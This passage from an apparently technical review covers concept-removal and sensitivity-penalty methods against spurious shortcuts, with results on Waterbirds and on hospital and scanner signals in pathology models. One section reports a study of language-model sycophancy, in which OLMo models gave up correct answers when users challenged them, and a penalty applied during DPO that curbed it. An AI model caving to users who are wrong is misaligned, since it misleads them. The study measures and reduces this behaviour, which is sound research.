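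A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each 1 or −1. Over water they always have the same sign, and over land they always have opposite signs, with both versions equally common. Each activation then averages zero over water and zero over land, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the covariance of a and b is 1 over water and −1 over land. The next layer can turn this difference into an ordinary feature with two ReLU units:

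ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) = |a + b|

The sum is 2 over water and 0 over land, so a single linear weight can now distinguish the two backgrounds. Fel and colleagues found the same kind of difference in the activations at block 9. LEACE had made the averages equal, but the activations still spread out in different directions over water and land.

*LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer in turn in case it becomes linearly readable again. This is a sensible response to what happened at block 9, but each erasure is still only linear, so a nonlinear head after the last one could read whatever remained in the covariances.

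### How training rebuilds the concept

A concept can also return in a form that is easier to detect. If an encoder continues to train after a projection, it can learn to represent the concept along another direction. Fel and colleagues analyse this in a model with a linear encoder and a linear head. Let w be the head's weights, P the projection and c the value of the removed concept. During training, the encoder weights that carry the concept change in proportion to

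−Pw × average(error × c)

Just after the removal, the predictions lack the concept's contribution, so their errors correlate with the concept. Training reduces those errors by restoring the concept along Pw, the part of the head's direction that the projection left intact. The formula doesn't depend on how completely the projection removed the concept, so training starts restoring it immediately, even after a perfect removal. In a simulation, the correlation between the concept and one of the activations passed to the head rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

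The head was already using Pw for legitimate evidence, so the rebuilt concept overlaps with that evidence and a second projection can damage both. Fel and colleagues showed this in a small network with nonlinear layers, where the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the concept and 65.2% without it. When they refitted the projection every 20 steps or less often, the concept returned in a linear form between refits. Each new projection then cut accuracy to about 50%, well below the 65.2% possible with the legitimate evidence alone.

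Refitting the projection at least every ten steps kept linear probes from finding the concept, but the network was still using it. Accuracy immediately after a new projection was about 80%, and a nonlinear probe could recover the concept almost perfectly. The network had learned to store the concept as a product with a legitimate feature, like the signs in the example above. Replacing the later nonlinear layer with a linear head reduced accuracy to 50%, because the head could not decode the product. These results show that a removed concept can survive this way, but they come from one run on artificial data and don't show how often it happens. They suggest that linear removal is safest immediately before a linear head.

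To check a removal, a developer should therefore fit a new linear probe after training, then a nonlinear one at the same layer, and repeat the test at later layers. Testing only the original direction would miss a concept that the model now encodes elsewhere. Probes measure only whether the concept can be read from the activations, so the developer must also test whether the predictions change with the concept.

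### Penalising the head's sensitivity

Instead of hiding the background from the model, one can train the model to give the same prediction when the background changes. Let z be the activations at the chosen layer, s(z) the score that the later layers compute from them, and v the concept direction. The gradient ∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each activation, so ∇s(z)·v is how fast it changes as the concept increases. Fel and colleagues add the square of this quantity to the training loss:

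loss = task loss + λ × average of (∇s(z)·v)²

The strength λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with the task. For a linear head with weights w, the gradient is w, so the penalty is λ(w·v)². It pushes the head's weight on the concept, w·v, towards zero but doesn't require changing v·z, the amount of the concept in the activations. If a pneumothorax head gives the drain a weight of 3, the penalty is 9λ, which training can avoid by making the head use the lung edge instead.

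Another version, called Gradient × Input, also multiplies by the concept activation:

penalty = λ × average of [(∇s(z)·v)(z·v)]²

With a linear head, the quantity in square brackets is the concept's contribution to the score. Fel and colleagues tested seven such measures. One of them, "Shuffle", replaces an image's concept activation with that of another image and penalises the resulting change in the score. With a linear head and fixed activations, the seven penalties differ only by a constant factor, so they lead to the same solution whenever the head can do the task equally well without the concept.

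The idea is older than their study. A 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons penalises a model for using parts of the image that an expert considers irrelevant. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from 2024, applies the same idea to a concept direction. Delzer and Bender explain that it belongs to the same family as P-ClArC, but penalises the model's sensitivity to the direction instead of projecting the direction out. It therefore suits artefacts that nobody could outline in an image, such as a stain or a change in brightness. It needs artefact labels for at least some images, so poor labels can leave it penalising the wrong direction.

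The penalty applies to a particular score, so a developer can discourage the use of a drain to predict pneumothorax without affecting the prediction of medical devices. Fel and colleagues also made penalties that apply only when another concept is present. They trained one golf-ball classifier to rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball, which zeroing a concept for every input could not achieve. On pictures with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%.

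### Results on Waterbirds

Training all of DINOv2 with a penalty on its last layer gave a worst-group accuracy between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. With a frozen encoder, all seven penalties gave more than 95% with a linear head and more than 94% with a nonlinear one. At block 9, they gave between 85.9% and 93.8%, more than projection, LEACE or INLP did there.

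These results are impressive because the background predicted the training labels at least as well as the bird did. The extra information came from the 64 birds shown on both backgrounds. The same penalties worked less well on CheXpert, where Fel and colleagues had no such pairs and trained only a linear head.

When the encoder was frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Penalising the difference of means with Gradient × Input gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while penalising an ordinary logistic probe's direction gave about 80%. A direction chosen only to separate the backgrounds as cleanly as possible gave 61% with a linear head and 63% with a nonlinear one. This supports the earlier finding that the best direction for detecting an artefact may be a poor one for correcting it.

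The direction also needs updating when the encoder can change. When the background direction was fixed at the start, the penalty made the model insensitive to it, but the encoder moved the background to a new direction. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction from the same paired images every 100 steps in their main experiments. In a separate test with Gradient × Input, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95% and kept it there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the model's dependence on the background grew back each time, and accuracy dropped more sharply after each update. The right interval depends on how fast the encoder is learning.

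Some penalties meant only to stop the model from using the background erased it. At the last layer, the plain gradient penalty and two penalties based on adding random noise left the background almost perfectly detectable along the original direction. Gradient × Input, however, made the activations for land and water backgrounds collapse onto each other, and even a new nonlinear probe failed to find the background. This happens because the penalty multiplies the head's sensitivity to the concept by z·v. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking either factor, and the encoder controls z·v directly. Integrated Gradients and Deletion also contain z·v as a factor.

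A developer can prevent this by treating z·v as a constant when computing the gradient of the penalty, so that the penalty doesn't train the encoder to shrink it. When Fel and colleagues did so, the background remained readable. At the last layer, however, the penalties that erased the background also gave the highest accuracy, so keeping it readable may reduce accuracy by a few points. There was no such conflict at block 9, where the original direction had an AUC between 0.98 and 1.0 under every penalty.

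### Sycophancy in language models

Fel and colleagues applied the same penalty to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They measured it by asking the model multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answers were incorrect, and counting how often it changed them. Earlier work had found that OLMo 3, an open language model, became much more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the preferred reply in each pair over the rejected one.

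The cause was difficult to find in the data. A language model judge classified fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly. A likely explanation is that most preferred replies came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and most rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so training on the contrast between the two may pass on the trait even when no individual reply shows it.

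To find a sycophancy direction, the team collected 4,706 conversations in which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, before DPO, answered correctly and was then challenged. The model gave up the correct answer in 2,217 of them and kept it in 2,489. The team used the difference between the average activations in these two sets as the direction. During DPO, they penalised how much the preference margin depended on this direction. The margin is how strongly the model favours one reply over the other. In the run they examined most closely, they used Gradient × Input at layer 17 of 32 and updated the direction every ten steps.

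The penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO, and the model still made nearly all the usual gains on six benchmarks. Filtering the data, changing the rewards and using special training prompts worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by giving up some of DPO's benefits. The Noise and Shuffle penalties also failed, although Shuffle had been the most accurate for the image classifier at block 9 on Waterbirds.

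Gradient × Input also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, using penalty strengths in the same range, 0.1 to 1. The result for the largest model is less certain because DPO had increased its sycophancy less. The direction and the test both came from challenges to multiple-choice answers, so the experiment provides less evidence about other kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a bad essay.

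In the 7-billion-parameter model, the concept remained readable after training. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophantic replies fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still detected them perfectly. Most of the correction took place just below the penalised layer. Copying five consecutive blocks from the corrected model into the ordinary DPO model reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and kept average benchmark accuracy within 0.6 points of the ordinary model's.

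## Scanner, stain and hospital signals in pathology models

Sun and colleagues removed ink and blur from their slide classifier, but those affect only some slides. Every slide in these collections is stained and scanned, and the stain and scanner affect every pixel. It is therefore not obvious which stain or scanner concept a reviewer should switch off, or what a slide without it would look like.

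### How a hospital marks its slides

To make a digital slide, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, dyes it and scans it. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink. Hospitals differ at every step. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) list differences in how hospitals sample, prepare, cut, stain and scan tissue. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) adds image resolution and storage. These differences give each hospital's slides a recognisable look unrelated to disease.

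A slide's appearance becomes a shortcut to the diagnosis when hospitals differ in both their patients and how their slides look. Delzer and Bender imagine one hospital that mainly does preventive examinations and another that specialises in breast cancer. If the first produces pinker slides and the second more purple ones, a model trained on slides from both can use colour to predict cancer.

Many slide classifiers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large encoder trained without labels on thousands to millions of slides. Developers keep the encoder fixed and train a small head for each task. Varied training slides don't necessarily make the encoder insensitive to stain and scanner because, as Kömen and colleagues point out, training without labels rewards an encoder for capturing any difference between images, including technical ones.

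The hospital signal is spread across several directions in the activations. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined the directions along which the activations of four encoders varied most, and could tell hospitals apart along several of them. Projecting out only one of these directions would leave the hospital signal in the others.

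Delzer and Bender ran into another difficulty when they applied P-ClArC, the projection method, to colour differences between two hospitals' slides. The method needs artefact-free images as its reference, but neither hospital's colour counts as artefact-free. They tried each hospital's images as the reference and treated the choice as a setting to tune.

### Reading the hospital and relying on it

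Kömen and colleagues (2026) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with tissue from 34 medical centres, and tested 20 foundation models on it. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' activations with 88–98% accuracy. Scanners are just as easy to recognise. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (2026), Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell five scanners apart on slides from one clinical trial and tested it on slides from another. It was 98.6–100% accurate for all eight encoders, so the scanner's effect on the activations must be similar across patient groups.

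Stain normalisation, the traditional remedy, shifts each image's colours towards those of a reference set. In the 2024 study, it made hospital recognition less accurate, but a linear classifier still distinguished two Dutch hospitals with over 97% accuracy for most encoders. Much of the hospital signature evidently comes from something other than overall colour.

None of this proves that a diagnosis depends on the hospital. To test that, Kömen and colleagues trained linear heads to separate tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 image patches from the two hospitals. The training sets ranged from one in which each hospital supplied equal numbers of both kinds to one in which all the tumour came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. The test set always had the opposite pattern. Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data and fell below 50%, worse than guessing,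 when hospital and label coincided. It was already noticeably lower when five sixths of one hospital's patches were tumour and five sixths of the other's were normal.

The encoders were the same in every case, so the activations contained good evidence of cancer, but the heads trained on biased data used hospital signals instead. Stain normalisation helped, but left accuracy below chance in the extreme case.

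The same experiments show why the strength of the hospital signal in an encoder is a poor guide to how much a classifier head relies on it. Newer encoders, such as UNI and Virchow, generally carried stronger hospital signals than older ones, but the heads built on them kept slightly more of their accuracy as the training data became more biased. A more detailed representation can make the hospital easier to identify while also giving the head better evidence of the disease.

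The 2025 paper *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* examined classifiers' mistakes for signs that they relied on hospital signals. It found that errors in identifying cancer types were attributable to images of other cancer types from the same centre, rather than random, as one would expect if a shared hospital signature made the wrong examples look similar. BIFOLD describes a similar error in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

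PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, lies between readability and reliance. It measures how far biology, rather than the medical centre, determines which images are neighbours in activation space (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). A high index means that images of similar tissue tend to lie close together, whichever centre they came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 and that models trained on more data tended to score higher. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a newer measure and finds that models rank in much the same order on different datasets. Choosing a more robust encoder is therefore a sensible first step, though even the best ones still carry the medical-centre signal.

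### Correcting a colour shortcut with eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender provide the most direct comparison of methods for removing a hospital shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to detect breast cancer that had spread, using lymph node images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a public collection. In the symmetric version of the training set, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the tumour images from the other. In the asymmetric version, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the tumour images came from one.

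Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images. A small group, such as tumour images from the "healthy" hospital, had eight of the training images and two of the validation images. The test set had 1,700 images in each of the four groups. On the symmetric version, the uncorrected network correctly classified 99% of the validation images but only 55.3% of the test images.

The team then applied five corrections to the same network. P-ClArC projected out the hospital direction. Unlike the original method, the team's version also trained the network further after the projection, so its scores do not measure the effect of projection alone. RR-ClArC penalised the network's sensitivity to the hospital direction. Group DRO, which focuses on the worst-performing groups, continued training from the biased network instead of starting from scratch. Last-layer reweighting, usually called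 deep feature reweighting, retrained only the final layer on a balanced set of 32 images, eight from each group.

The remaining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds new images. A generative model alters each training image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed too. If only the colour has changed, say from pink to purple, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. These images enlarge the small groups and weaken the link between colour and cancer. The method can work even if a group is empty, and it does not need labels for the shortcut.

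Delzer and Bender ran the same comparison on the other datasets they had used to test SpRAy: follicles, squares, smiling faces and blond hair. Each table cell gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by the worst-group accuracy, both in percent. All methods that needed group labels used the true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual |
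|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
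| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
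| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |

On the symmetric tumour images, the two methods that use a concept direction achieved the highest worst-group accuracy. RR-ClArC raised it from 9.2% to 68.7% and P-ClArC to 62.6%, compared with 53.9% for Group DRO and 23.0% for last-layer reweighting. Hospital signals generally spread over many directions, but here a single direction captured enough of the difference between the two hospitals to be useful. It probably helped that there were only two hospitals and that their images had visibly different colours.

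The order changed on the asymmetric version, where Group DRO led with 75.6% accuracy in the worst group and RR-ClArC reached only 54.9%. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.1%, so its gain in the worst group came with lower accuracy in other groups. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network for each version, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

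P-ClArC's projection improved average accuracy in all nine versions, and RR-ClArC's penalty did so in eight. RR-ClArC had higher average accuracy than P-ClArC on everything except the asymmetric tumour images, and higher worst-group accuracy in seven versions. However, it took longer to train, with some runs taking over 200 passes through the data, while P-ClArC never needed more than 25.

The lack of spare data hurt last-layer reweighting. The network had usually memorized the 32 balancing images during the original training, so it already classified them correctly and retraining had almost nothing to correct. On the follicle data, where the smallest group had 93 training images, the method had the second-best average accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy.

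The counterfactual method had the best average in six of the nine versions. It was the only one to make much difference to average accuracy on blond hair, where gender is too complex a cue for a simple correction. But the comparison favours this method. Bender helped to develop it, and the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, with many examples of the rare groups that the other methods did not have.

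The method also failed on the asymmetric tumour images, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The altered images looked plausible to them, but judging whether a generated patch of tissue really shows cancer takes a pathologist and is much harder than seeing whether a generated face is smiling.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

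With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image therefore changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between the corrected models in the table. Trying more settings makes the problem worse, because among many candidates some will classify both images correctly by luck. For P-ClArC, the team searched over 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to fit the direction and several ways of fitting it. For RR-ClArC, they also searched over penalty strengths from 0.1 to ten million.

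On the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC had its best validation score with the projection after the first layer, but its best test score with the projection at layer 6. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which may be why its results were steadier.

Inaccurate group labels made the choice even harder. Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method, on the five versions where it produced usable labels. The cells again show average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

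| Dataset, with SpRAy labels | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
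| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |

On the tumour images, both concept-direction methods now left the worst group below its uncorrected accuracy of 42.1%. For the smiling faces, RR-ClArC's average dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% because the model was chosen using mislabelled validation images, not because of the fitted direction. The candidate ranked twelfth on those images had been corrected successfully and would have done about as well on the test set as the model chosen with true labels.

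The hospital that supplied a slide is usually on record, so a developer can group the images by hospital without SpRAy. Adding validation images from the rare combinations would then probably help more than using a more elaborate correction method.

### EXPOSE: zeroing the features that reveal the scanner

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sparse autoencoder could separate scanner signals from biological ones. They used a classifier to choose which artefacts to remove, whereas Sun and colleagues had relied partly on pathologists. The task was to predict from small round samples of prostate tissue whether the cancer would return within five years of surgery.

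The encoder, H0-mini, describes each patch with 768 numbers, which the autoencoder turns into 3,840 features. Witte and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 8,141 matched pairs of images from two acquisition set-ups, ScanA and ScanB. They averaged each feature over the patches of a sample and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the set-ups. Features with large positive weights indicated ScanB, and those with large negative weights indicated ScanA. They ranked the features by weight, set the top ones to zero and trained a new linear head on ScanA images alone to predict relapse.

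Removing features that pointed to ScanB gave more consistent results than removing those that pointed to ScanA or choosing features by the size of their weight alone. The table gives the AUC for predicting relapse. The team did not train on the last four sets, which contain tissue prepared or digitised in other ways.

| Test images | Encoder only | All features | 256 zeroed | 3,500 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
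| ScanA | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| ScanB | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| "Spot" | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| "Thin" | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| "Thick" | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| "Long" | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average of the last four | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The gains were small. On ScanA and ScanB, most of the improvement came from using the autoencoder, and zeroing 256 features added about 0.003. On the new conditions, zeroing them made almost no difference. The average improved only after the team removed 3,500 features, or 91% of the dictionary, and on the "thin" images the plain encoder still did best.

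It is also doubtful that removing scanner information explains the improvement. The ranking runs from the features most typical of ScanB to those most typical of ScanA, so the 340 that remain are the most typical of ScanA and almost certainly still contain scanner information. These features may have suited the four new sets because all four are variants of ScanA. A head with only 340 inputs may also overfit less.

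The experiment contained no scanner shortcut, because all the training images for the relapse head came from ScanA and the scanner therefore could not predict who relapsed. The original head also ranked patients at least as well on ScanB as on ScanA. The scores of all ScanB patients might still have shifted up or down together, which would affect classifications made with a fixed cutoff but leave the AUC unchanged.

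Witte and colleagues also measured how the samples lay in activation space, with a variant of the robustness index. For each sample they took the 20 nearest neighbours and computed the share with the same relapse label, ȳ, and the share from the same set-up, d̄. With two labels and two set-ups, each share would be one half by chance, and the index is

index = (ȳ − 0.5) / 0.5 − (d̄ − 0.5) / 0.5

If 60% of neighbours shared the label and 90% shared the set-up, the index would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Zeroing the selected features raised the index steadily, while zeroing the same number of random features changed it little until the number reached 1,024. The features the classifier found therefore carry much of the difference between set-ups.

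Pictures of these features show that many responded to the same regions of tissue in both set-ups, and some to the empty background. They looked like ordinary tissue features whose strength changed with the scanner, so a pathologist shown the top images for one would probably have little reason to reject it.

### Adversarial removal of the hospital

An alternative is to train a small added network to make the hospital harder to identify. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) kept each encoder fixed and passed its activations through such a network, called the projection head. One classifier used the output to predict the type of breast cancer, and another used it to predict the hospital. As in adversarial debiasing, the projection head was trained against the hospital classifier. A gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of that classifier's gradient before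 it reached the projection head.

The data were 4,029 patches from four American hospitals. With UNI as the encoder, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, and the AUC for the type of cancer fell from 0.98 to 0.96. Across all 11 encoders, the cancer AUC never fell by more than 0.02. Removal was less complete for some encoders, such as Phikon-v2, where the hospital AUC was still 0.76.

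The small loss in accuracy is encouraging, but the evidence of removal is weaker than it looks. Zhang does not describe training a new classifier on the finished projection. If the hospital scores come from the classifier used in the adversarial training, they show only that this classifier could no longer identify the hospital, and Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training can leave much of a concept in place. Zhang also balanced the cohort by disease and hospital, so hospital information would have been of little use to a diagnostic head even before the projection. The test slides came from the same four hospitals. A test on a fifth hospital, or on data where hospital and cancer type were correlated, would be better evidence of whether diagnosis had become more reliable.

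### The same tissue on several scanners

Pathology is better suited to this kind of test than chest radiology because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several scanners. The images then differ only in the scanner used, much like the images in which Fel and colleagues placed the same birds on both land and water.

Henriksen and colleagues used such rescans to measure reliance directly. They trained models to predict the outcome of bowel cancer and tested them on 2,875 patients. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another, from the same tumour, stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. With six of the eight encoders, the models classified two images of the same patient the same way in 85–91% of cases. Agreement was about 82% with Phikon-v2 and 75% with Hibou-L. A model that changes its answer for one patient in ten is worrying, even though some of the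 disagreement may be legitimate because two sections of a tumour are not identical.

To correct this, they left the encoders alone and added two terms to the loss of the head. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores that the model gives one section on two scanners, then

loss = task loss + λ(s₁ − s₂)² + μ × (contrastive term)

The contrastive term pulls together the representations of the same spot imaged on different scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. Like the penalties on a concept direction, the λ term discourages the model from changing its answer when only the artefact changes. But it doesn't require naming the artefact or finding a direction for it, so it suits a signal that is spread over many features.

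Agreement rose above 93% for the same six encoders, and the ranking of patients by outcome improved significantly for seven of the eight. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC with the Virchow2 encoder rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement rose from 80% to 97%. Making the model less sensitive to the scanner therefore improved its predictions on patients from outside the training data. However, very high penalty weights reduced accuracy, and the best setting differed widely between encoders and tasks.

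When Henriksen and colleagues tested the two terms separately, the score term produced nearly all of the improvement in prediction consistency, while the contrastive term had modest and uneven effects. This supports reducing a model's reliance on a spurious concept rather than making the concept harder to read from its activations, since the term that acts on the final answer was more effective than the one that makes the internal representations alike. Using both terms gave the most consistent gains in accuracy. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that a different contrastive loss helped a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation work across scanners, with equal or better accuracy.

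Rescans can also help correct the activations themselves. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses paired rescans to learn how the shift a scanner causes in some regions of a slide relates to the shift in others. It then estimates the shift in one region from other regions of the same slide. On five scanners, this correction reduced the distance between a region's activations and those from the target scanner by only 16.3–38.5%, even though it was tailored to each slide.

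Retraining the encoder improves robustness further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366, with the encoders converging on an index of about 0.9. However, on one of the benchmark's datasets, images of the same class became slightly less likely to be neighbours for every encoder. A hospital that only has access to a finished encoder cannot retrain it, but it can still rescan some of its slides and train the head to give the same answer for every scan of a slide.
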